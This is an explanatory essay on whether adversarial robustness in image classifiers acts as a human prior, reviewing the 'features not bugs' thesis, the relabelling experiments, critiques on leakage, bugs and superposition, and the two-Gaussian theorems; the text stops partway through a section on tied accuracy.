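# Robustness as a human prior: why training data alone may not make a model use the features people use

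## What does it mean to call robustness a human prior?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Image classifiers, which label photographs, are mostly bad at this. Someone with access to a classifier can alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice and make the classifier name the wrong object, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. For several years, they tended to treat such examples as defects that better models or more data would presumably remove.

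Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT offered a different account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that classifiers go wrong on these photographs because they respond to patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label, even on ordinary photographs. Rewarding a classifier only for accuracy does not make it favour ears and tails over such patterns. People have that preference, and on this account someone has to build it into the training. Robustness is a human prior in this sense, since a "prior" in machine learning is a preference that a learner brings to its data and does not draw from them.

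### Standard training

An image classifier is a function from pictures to labels. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A 32-by-32-pixel photograph from CIFAR-10, a widely used research dataset with ten classes, is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a label from this list using many adjustable constants, called parameters and written $\theta$.

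The data distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, describes how often each picture and its correct label occur together. For example, grey cats are common and green ones are not. Nobody can write $\mathcal{D}$ down, so engineers work with samples from it. They fit the classifier to one sample, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another, the test set.

To fit it they need a loss, a number $L_\theta(x,y)$ that is large when the classifier does badly on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. Standard training searches for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

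$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the distribution, which in practice means an average over the training set. The formula has no term for how the classifier reaches its answer or for pictures that the distribution never produces.

### The panda

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a network called GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and worked out for every number in the picture whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. They then moved every number by the same tiny amount, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raised it:

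$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the new picture looks the same as the original to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, that reprints both images.

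Each change is negligible on its own, but an ImageNet picture at the usual size holds about 150,000 numbers, and the changes all push the calculation the same way, so their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks with different designs and different training sets often misclassify the same altered picture.

More than a decade of work has not closed the gap with human vision. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst change an attacker may make, here at most 8/255 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can try every such change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they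 have and count the images still labeled correctly. This count can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature, which a classifier might rely on, as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. How furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is any obscure weighted sum of pixel values. For simplicity, they use a task with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one.

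A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the correct label, that is, if for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so its average measures how well the feature predicts the label.

A useful feature is **robust** if the correlation survives an adversary. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the perturbation set, the collection of changes $\delta$ that the adversary may make to $x$. Then for some $\gamma > 0$

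$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where "inf" picks out the lowest value the adversary can force. A **non-robust** or brittle feature is one that is useful but fails this second test for every $\gamma$, down to and including zero. It helps on ordinary pictures, and an adversary can cancel it or turn it round.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already drawn the distinction with an artificial problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. All the other inputs are noise with variance one, centred very slightly to the label's side of zero. With 10,000 of these noisy inputs and an offset of 0.04, each one alone is nearly useless for predicting the label, but their average has the right sign more than 99.9% of the time. On the scale of the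 first formula, the single clear input scores 0.90 and the average, once rescaled, scores 0.97. If an adversary can move every input by up to 0.08, the clear input's score drops to 0.82, while the average's drops to −0.97 because its centre crosses to the wrong side of zero. The clear input is therefore a robust feature and the average is a brittle one, although the average predicts the label better on unaltered data.

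That verdict depends on the figure of 0.08. With a limit of 0.01, the average would keep a score of about 0.73 on the same data and count as robust. "Robust" therefore describes a feature together with a perturbation set, and people choose the set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, say that for images they choose it to capture perceptual similarity, meaning which pictures look alike to us. The usual set contains every change that moves no number by more than $\varepsilon$, which researchers who use it know is a crude stand-in for perceptual similarity. Tsipras and colleagues say the right set depends on the domain and mention rotations, shifts and smooth distortions as other candidates.

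Robust features can differ from human-like features, which are the ones people perceive and use for the task. Mądry's lecture slides, *Are All Features Created Equal?*, cite a medical classifier that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the picture had a ruler in it. A ruler survives any tiny change to the pixels, so its presence can easily be a robust feature, but no doctor would treat it as a sign of cancer. A human-like feature can also be brittle. If the perturbation set included changes of colour, colour would become a brittle feature for telling lemons from limes, even though shoppers use it all the time.

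### What adversarial training adds

In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight $w_f$, and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest loss is the negative of the average of the label $y$ times that total. Each feature contributes $-w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$ to this loss, the negative of its weight times its usefulness, so the loss does not depend on whether an adversary could reverse the feature.

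Adversarial training changes the objective so that it does appear. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part, the maximum, is an attack that finds the allowed change to each training picture that most raises the current classifier's loss. The outer part is ordinary fitting on the altered pictures. In practice, the program moves a training picture's pixel values a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the picture back into the perturbation set if it has left, and repeats this several times. Then it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, and starts again with an attack on the updated classifier.

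Adversarial training gives each altered picture the label of the original, which adds new information. The training set has a label for one panda photograph, and the adversarial objective extends that label to every picture within an allowed distance of it, almost none of which anyone has looked at. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to requesting labels for new pictures, except that a rule copies the label of the nearest labelled picture instead of a person choosing one. The rule is still a human judgement, because somebody decided how far the label may be copied.

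The maximum matters too, because training on random changes does not give the same robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on networks that read handwritten digits. Without either, a network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Adversarial training lowered the error to 17.9%, while two networks trained on randomly perturbed digits had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so a classifier can withstand them and still depend on a pattern that a deliberate change would reverse.

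### Priors and invariances

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely, and often call the same thing an "inductive bias". Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, so a method that picks one must have some basis for the choice besides the points. Gordon and desJardins quote a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that covers any such basis. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) count explicit probabilities, penalties added to the loss, and the design of the network itself as inductive biases.

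Many priors take the form of an invariance, which means that the model gives the same answer when the input changes in a specified way. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for vision, are the usual example. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so a filter that detects a pattern in the left corner also detects it in the right. Engineers already believed that an object's position is mostly irrelevant to what it is, so they built that belief into the network instead of leaving it to be learned from data.

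Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, treat adversarial training as a prior of the same kind. If people choose perturbations that don't affect their own judgments, a model trained against those perturbations must learn to ignore them too, which encourages it to use features like the ones people use. This isn't guaranteed, since two systems can ignore the same changes and still rely on different features.

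The word "prior" is used a little loosely here. In the narrow sense, a prior breaks ties between functions that fit the data equally well, whereas adversarial training can select a function that fits less well. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a simple linear classifier gets more than 99% accuracy on unaltered data with standard training and 95% with adversarial training, because it then relies on a single clear input instead of the average of many noisy inputs. Strong Bayesian priors behave in much the same way when the evidence is limited. Ilyas and colleagues arrive at the idea of a prior through a mathematical model with two Gaussian clouds of data, and they treat the adversary's strength as controlling the balance between the prior and the data.

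### The argument in four steps

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon". An adversarial perturbation looks like meaningless noise because people cannot see the pattern it alters. Mądry's slides illustrate this by renaming dogs and cats "tap" and "toc". In training, the class names are arbitrary labels and the pictures are arrays of numbers, so a rule that uses invisible patterns is as valid as one that uses snouts, and there is "no reason for our models to favor the 'human' one".

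They argue that this affects interpretability, the effort to explain in human terms what a model is doing. If a classifier depends partly on patterns people cannot perceive, an explanation that mentions only snouts and ears is incomplete, and a complete one will not make sense to its reader. Simplifying the explanation afterwards does not solve the problem. They write that models that are both robust and interpretable will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar point about robustness alone in 2014, arguing that standard training does not require models to resist adversarial examples, so the training procedure has to encode that requirement somehow.

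Ilyas and colleagues do not number their steps. Set out in order, the case is this:

1. Brittle features are predictive. Some patterns that an imperceptible change can reverse still correlate with the correct label on ordinary data. (The main evidence is an experiment in which networks learned to classify normal photographs from a training set whose labels looked wrong to people.)
2. Standard training rewards only predictiveness.
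3. So nothing in training favours human-like features over other features that predict equally well.
4. So if people want a model to prefer human-like features, they must specify that preference from outside the data.

The argument is still influential. *Natural Jammers* (2026) credits it with a prevailing view of non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts". That description is harsher than the original argument, which treated the features as perfectly good evidence. However, each step of the argument is open to challenge.

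Researchers are still testing whether, and how widely, brittle features are predictive. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) studies this question in medical images, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, allow for both kinds. In their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), they say they never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them.

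The loss formula rewards only predictiveness, but a network's design and the method of searching for its parameters also affect which function training produces. Someone could therefore accept the claim about the formula and still argue that something in training favours human-like features. The data may also carry traces of human preferences, since people took the photographs and chose the labels. A sceptic can also ask whether more data, or different data, would remove the need to specify the preference from outside. Someone who accepts all four steps still has to say what the preference is, and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value only very roughly describes what people regard as the same picture.

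## Are brittle features genuinely predictive?

Step 1 of the argument, that brittle features predict the label on ordinary pictures, is a claim about data. If it is false, and attacks only exploit quirks of particular networks, better training might remove those quirks without anyone having to supply a human preference. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish "World 1", where an attack manipulates something the classifier uses that doesn't help on real photographs, from "World 2", where an attack flips something that does help.

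### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that should give different results in the two worlds:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. They picked a target class for each training photograph.
3. They altered the photograph, within a small limit, until the classifier assigned it to the target class.
4. They threw away the true label and filed the altered photograph under the target class, so that a picture anyone would call a dog might now carry the label "cat".
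5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

They picked targets in two ways. In one version the target was random. In the other a fixed rule permuted the classes, so that, for instance, every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". They ran both on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes. The new classifiers had these accuracies on the ordinary test photographs:

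| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content of a training picture has almost nothing to do with its label, so a classifier that learned only from visible content should barely beat guessing. With permuted labels, it should do worse. Shapes and colours predict the permuted label perfectly in training, so a classifier that relied on them would call cats deer in the test and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy with permuted labels is therefore more surprising than the 63.3% with random targets, although it is lower.

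Neither result should occur in World 1. The new classifier could still learn the first classifier's quirk from the altered pictures, but the quirk would not help it classify unaltered photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the permuted set. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that set. We would expect this if attacks transfer between networks because the networks rely on the same brittle features.

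### Could something else explain the result?

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a weakness in the random-label version. An attack mainly changes brittle features, but it can also shift robust ones slightly. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label starts at zero and the attack raises it to 0.1, which may be enough for a new classifier to learn from. If cats and dogs swap labels, the agreement starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9.

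To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10's test pictures was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the permuted set. Some of the 63.3% therefore comes from robust features, so the permuted result is more reliable evidence that brittle features are predictive. More flexible robust features might leak more than these ten did.

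Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), interpreted the result as distillation, in which a new network inherits an old one's behaviour by training on its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues accept a version of this. They reply that the new network cannot be copying the old one's parameters, because the result holds even when the two networks have different designs. It could be copying the old one's features, but that is their own hypothesis. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, since the new network can only do well on unmodified photographs if the features it copied were informative.

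### Medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the random-target version on five medical tasks, using small images from the MedMNIST collection. The networks trained only on relabelled images scored well above chance on all five. Their balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, was 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue slides), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays with two classes), where guessing gives 50%. Goh's worry about leakage applies to the tasks with many classes, but less to pneumonia. With only two classes, a target that differs from the true label must be the other class, so the relabelling is a permutation.

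The study also measured what a network loses when training discourages brittle features. It compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, first on ordinary test images and then on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, altered contrast and JPEG compression:

| | PathMNIST | OctMNIST (retinal scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, standard training | 88.55% | 82.90% |
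| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted images, standard training | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Corrupted images, adversarial training | 45.78% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, discouraging brittle features lowered performance on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images, adversarial training did better on every task except PneumoniaMNIST, where even the network trained only on brittle features still performed well.

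So brittle features are useful in the defined sense. They need not predict anything once the images come from a slightly different process, and no attacker has to be involved. The experiment has limits: the images were 32 pixels square, the corruptions were synthetic, and none of the networks trained on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap. (Whether such training could supply the human preference by itself is a separate question, which comes later.)

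### Attacks that carry nothing to learn

The relabelling result shows that one standard way of attacking a network flips predictive features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that another way does not. The method attacks one network, $f$, while holding ten similar networks, $f_i$, to the correct answer. It searches for a small change to the picture $x$ that makes this sum low:

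$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class. The second penalises any change that would also mislead the other networks, which should rule out changes to a pattern they all use. The attack still fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, but it fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

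Nakkiran then repeated the permuted-label experiment with both attacks. A classifier trained on pictures from the standard attack got 23.7% of ordinary test pictures right. One trained on pictures from the modified attack got 2.5% right and gave 75.9% of the test pictures the permuted label, as it would if it had learned from the visible shapes. The modified attack's adversarial examples are bugs in the World 1 sense. They also serve as a control for the original experiment, because they show that training on altered, mislabelled pictures does not automatically produce good accuracy.

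In another of Nakkiran's examples, a network becomes vulnerable without relying on brittle features. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise on the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can tell black from white even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Yet when Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. The vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, and stopping training earlier would have prevented it without any information about which features people prefer.

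This sort of case threatens the thesis, but it is unclear how typical it is. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, but reply that fixing them will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as others come from useful features.

Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every data distribution has features that satisfy it. For example, a robust feature can be combined with a pattern that is almost absent from real pictures but easy for an attacker to introduce. The sum is useful and brittle, although all its usefulness comes from the robust part. Goh (2019) raised such "contaminated" features in a companion comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes them, but argue that the permuted-label result rules them out as the explanation. If the features were contaminated, an attack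 would flip only the useless part, and the new classifier would tie the robust part to the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore supports the stronger claim that some brittle features are predictive without relying on a robust part, which the definition does not require.

### How common are the bugs?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. It attacks one network and shows both the original and the altered picture to four others, which have the same design and training but different random starting points. The score is the distance between the four networks' average outputs on the two pictures, divided by the typical distance between clean pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the picture had changed class, so the attack has presumably altered a predictive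 feature. A score near 0 suggests an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to one network.

On CIFAR-10, very weak attacks succeeded mostly through bugs and stronger ones mostly through features. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful ones scored below 0.1. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the limit researchers commonly use for this dataset. The measure counts whatever several networks share as a feature of the data. A flaw common to all networks of one design would therefore also score high, so these figures may understate the bugs.

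The next experiment bears on whether better learning could do without a human prior. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a general-purpose training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters shift a little. It uses no judgement about which pictures look alike to people. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under that attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the brittle features stayed just as brittle. The smallest change per pixel value that could manipulate them averaged 0.013 with or without the method, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

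A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well than the relabelling one. They rewrote training pictures to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and found that standard training on the rewritten pictures gave a fairly robust classifier. They inferred that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. When *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated this, the classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 still exploited brittle features, which had apparently survived the rewriting or formed again from what was left. The paper attributes this to robust features being built out of many brittle ones, so that filtering cannot cleanly separate the two. This weakens the claim that one can locate the vulnerability in the data, but not the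 claim that brittle features predict labels.

### Other ways of learning

All of this evidence concerns networks that learn from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether brittle features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They took pictures containing only the brittle features of a label-trained network and trained new networks on them by three label-free methods: matching different views of one picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier on each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural pictures.

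On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four methods, including label training, was 0.307 for brittle features and 0.791 for robust ones. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and that only robust features are truly useful.

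That conclusion depends on a stricter idea of usefulness than the thesis needs. Step 1 is the claim that brittle features correlate with the label, and training without labels may not lead a network to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly because of that correlation. The pictures also came from a label-trained network, so they favour label training. The result does undermine the idea that brittle features are fixed in the data and that any learner will find them, since the ones a network uses depend heavily on the training method.

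Li and colleagues found no sign that a better method would avoid brittle features. Even networks trained on the rewritten "robust" pictures had very little robustness under any of the four methods.

### Superposition

A more fundamental challenge is the view that brittleness comes from inside the network. A layer with $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than $d$ concepts, each with its own direction, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is normal, giving the example of ResNet-18, a common network that sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes using 512 numbers.

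Let $h$ be the state of the layer, $v_i$ the direction for concept $i$, and $a_i$ the strength with which that concept is active. When the network reads off concept $j$, it gets

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from other concepts, which stays small on ordinary pictures because most concepts are inactive. An attacker can nudge many unrelated concepts at once, choosing the direction of each nudge so that the overlaps add up. If 200 concepts that have nothing to do with cats each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, nudging each by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 1.

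Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 units and reconstruct them. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between features in similar small networks to derive the best possible attack, then compared it with the attacks found by a standard search. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the overlaps differed and 98% of the time when they coincided.

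The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly, by how easily a second network could break the classifier's internal states into separate concepts. This was easier for robust classifiers. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. It increased the number of concepts networks represented on simple tasks with capacity to spare, and reduced it only when the task was demanding for their size.

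If superposition fully explained adversarial vulnerability, the thesis would change considerably. The vulnerability would be a side effect of representing more features than the network has dimensions, and a network with enough dimensions might lose it without anyone specifying a human preference. Gorton and Lewis are less hopeful, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one, and removing it would reduce the network's capacity.

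The account also has to explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered pictures encode interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on real photographs. This is possible, but their experiments do not test it, and the permuted version of the relabelling experiment is difficult to explain this way. In that version, the new network starts with no circuit for cats, and the visible cats in its training set are all labelled as another class. It is hard to see how the network learns to recognise real cats unless the perturbations resemble something in real cat photographs.

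The two accounts may be compatible. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and trace the pattern of overlaps to correlations in the data. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for brittle features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak inputs, so it had fewer features to represent. This result was partly built into the setup, because an attack of fixed size overwhelms a weak input more easily than a strong one, and the network had no labels to predict. Still, it shows how brittle features could contribute to superposition.

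### How much of the premise survives

Step 1 requires only that some brittle features predict the label, and the permuted-label result establishes this fairly well for standard image datasets. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported 33.4% accuracy in its own replication, which is lower than the original 43.7% but far above what visible features could give. The medical results extend the finding to other kinds of images, but with less protection against leakage.

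Brittle features are predictive, but in a narrower sense than the title "Not Bugs, They Are Features" suggests. They predict labels for pictures like the training pictures, and often stop doing so under blur or noise. Which ones a network picks up depends on how it learns. Some adversarial examples are unrelated to these features, and better training can remove many of those. But in the best test so far of how much this helps, sharpness-aware minimisation gave only 0.6% accuracy under attack at 8/255, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid a human prior.

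## Does it follow that the data do not favour human-like features?

If brittle features predict labels and standard training rewards only prediction, then nothing in training favours human-like features over others that predict equally well, which is step 3. Much depends on whether the features do predict equally well. When brittle features predict better than human-like ones, the data favour them, in the sense that a classifier using them is right more often. When the two predict equally well, accuracy can't determine which the model uses, so something else in training must. Ilyas and colleagues give a mathematical example of each case.

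### The two-Gaussian model

The main example has two equally common classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. The inputs of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, one centred on $\mu_*$ and the other on $-\mu_*$. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The learner estimates the centre $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ by choosing the values that make the observed points most probable. It then classifies a new input $x$ by

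$$\mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

The weight on a direction therefore grows with the distance between the classes along it and shrinks with the spread. A direction that barely separates the classes can still get a large weight if the spread along it is very small.

Suppose the centres are $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(-1,\,-0.1)$, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.05 on the second. The best linear classifier gives the coordinates weights of $1/1^2 = 1$ and $0.1/0.05^2 = 40$, and it is right 98.7% of the time. If an adversary can move each point by a straight-line distance of up to 0.2, its accuracy falls to about 9%, because 0.2 is four standard deviations along the second coordinate and the centres are only two from the midpoint. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84.1% of the time without the adversary and 78.8% with it.

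The last column of this table gives the adversary the same limit of 0.2 but measures the distance after stretching the second coordinate twentyfold:

| Classifier | No adversary | Limit of 0.2, ordinary distance | Limit of 0.2, stretched distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier | 98.7% | 9.0% | 97.9% |
| First coordinate only | 84.1% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Second coordinate only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% |

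The labelled points and their frequencies are the same in every column. Only the distance measure for the adversary's moves changes, yet the second coordinate is a brittle feature under one measure and a robust feature under the other. Someone who had only the labelled points could not work out which measure to use.

A ruler taken from the data, measuring every direction in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), would not exclude the sort of feature that people want to exclude. In this example, it is exactly the stretched ruler, by which the second coordinate is robust.

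### The two theorems

Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues turns this mismatch between rulers into a formula. The adversary moves points so as to raise the learner's loss, but pays a penalty for distance at a rate $C$. For a learner that has estimated the clouds correctly, the extra loss is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix, and "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A coordinate with variance $s$ contributes $\big(\tfrac{Cs}{Cs-1}\big)^2 - 1$. With $C = 800$ in the example above, the wide coordinate contributes 0.0025 and the thin one contributes 3. If the two coordinates shared the same total variance equally, the sum would be 0.01. The theorem shows that, in general, the extra loss for a fixed total variance is smallest when the cloud is round, because the data's distance measure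 and the adversary's then differ only by a constant factor.

The theorem does not show that the mismatch causes misclassification, because its loss measures how improbable the moved points are under the learned model and does not count wrong answers. The centres do not appear in this formula, so it would give the same total even if both classes had the same average second coordinate. In that case the classifier would not use that coordinate, and no move along it could change an answer. The mismatch can cause misclassification only if the thin direction also helps separate the classes, as it does here.

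Theorem 2 describes what a learner estimates if it trains against an adversary that is limited to straight-line moves. It finds the true centres, but instead of the true covariance it learns

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

When the adversary is weak, $\lambda$ is very large and $\Sigma_r$ is almost the true covariance. As the adversary gets stronger, $\lambda$ falls and the identity matrix, which describes a round cloud, makes up more of the mixture. The learner therefore measures distance with a blend of the data's metric and the adversary's.

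In the worked example, an adversary whose moves have a root-mean-square size of 0.2 gives a $\lambda$ of about 21. The learner then behaves as though the second coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.245 instead of 0.05. Its weight on that coordinate drops from 40 times the weight on the first to 1.8 times. The resulting classifier gets about 88% of unaltered points right and about 78% when the adversary can move any point by up to 0.2. (Ilyas and colleagues prove the theorem for a slightly relaxed problem that fixes the average size of the moves. The relaxation becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows, so a two-dimensional case is only an illustration.)

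They call robust training a prior because the labelled points give no reason to treat the thin coordinate as wider than it is. That reason comes from the metric used to limit the adversary's changes to the inputs.

### When brittle features add accuracy

In the worked example, the data favour the brittle coordinate. The best linear classifier beats the first coordinate alone by more than 14 points, and no linear classifier keeps more than about 80% accuracy against moves of 0.2. Step 3 is true here but understates the difficulty, because standard training pushes the learner towards the brittle coordinate. Anyone who wants the robust classifier has to accept more mistakes on ordinary data.

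*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proves that the lowest achievable error under attack equals the lowest achievable ordinary error if and only if some classifier with the lowest ordinary error has a strict margin. A classifier has a strict margin when inputs within the adversary's reach of its decision boundary have probability zero. If no optimal classifier has such a margin, robustness requires giving up some accuracy.

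Nobody knows the optimal classifier for photographs, so it is hard to say whether real datasets pass this test. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, drew on studies in which people judged altered pictures. They concluded that CIFAR-10 fails the test for changes larger than researchers normally allow, but left the question open for changes of the usual size.

Suggala and colleagues also object to the usual definition of an attack, which counts any small change that alters the classifier's answer, even if the picture now really shows something else. They would count a change only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the same answer before and after it. They assume that this reference classifier is the most accurate one possible, which is reasonable when people supplied the labels. Under these assumptions, accuracy and robustness never conflict.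 If there is also only one optimal rule, standard training would find it without an adversary, given unlimited data and no restriction on the functions it may learn.

This is a serious challenge to step 3. It suggests that data labelled by people do favour agreement with people, because people wrote the answers. However, the result doesn't cover labels that record something people cannot see. If the label on a scan comes from a later biopsy, an invisible pattern may predict it better than any radiologist can, and the most accurate classifier will then differ from the human one. A model can also agree with people's answers without using the same features. Finally, the argument holds only if the optimal rule is unique, which it often is not.

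### When accuracy is tied

The other example from Ilyas and colleagues is a problem that many classifiers solve perfectly. One of them is also perfectly robust, and it ignores a second coordinate that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues state that any standard loss function will still produce an accurate but brittle classifier, and that only robust training finds the robust one. The likely reason is that standard losses reward confidence as well as correct answers, so using a second predictive coordinate can lower the loss even when the classifier already makes no mistakes.

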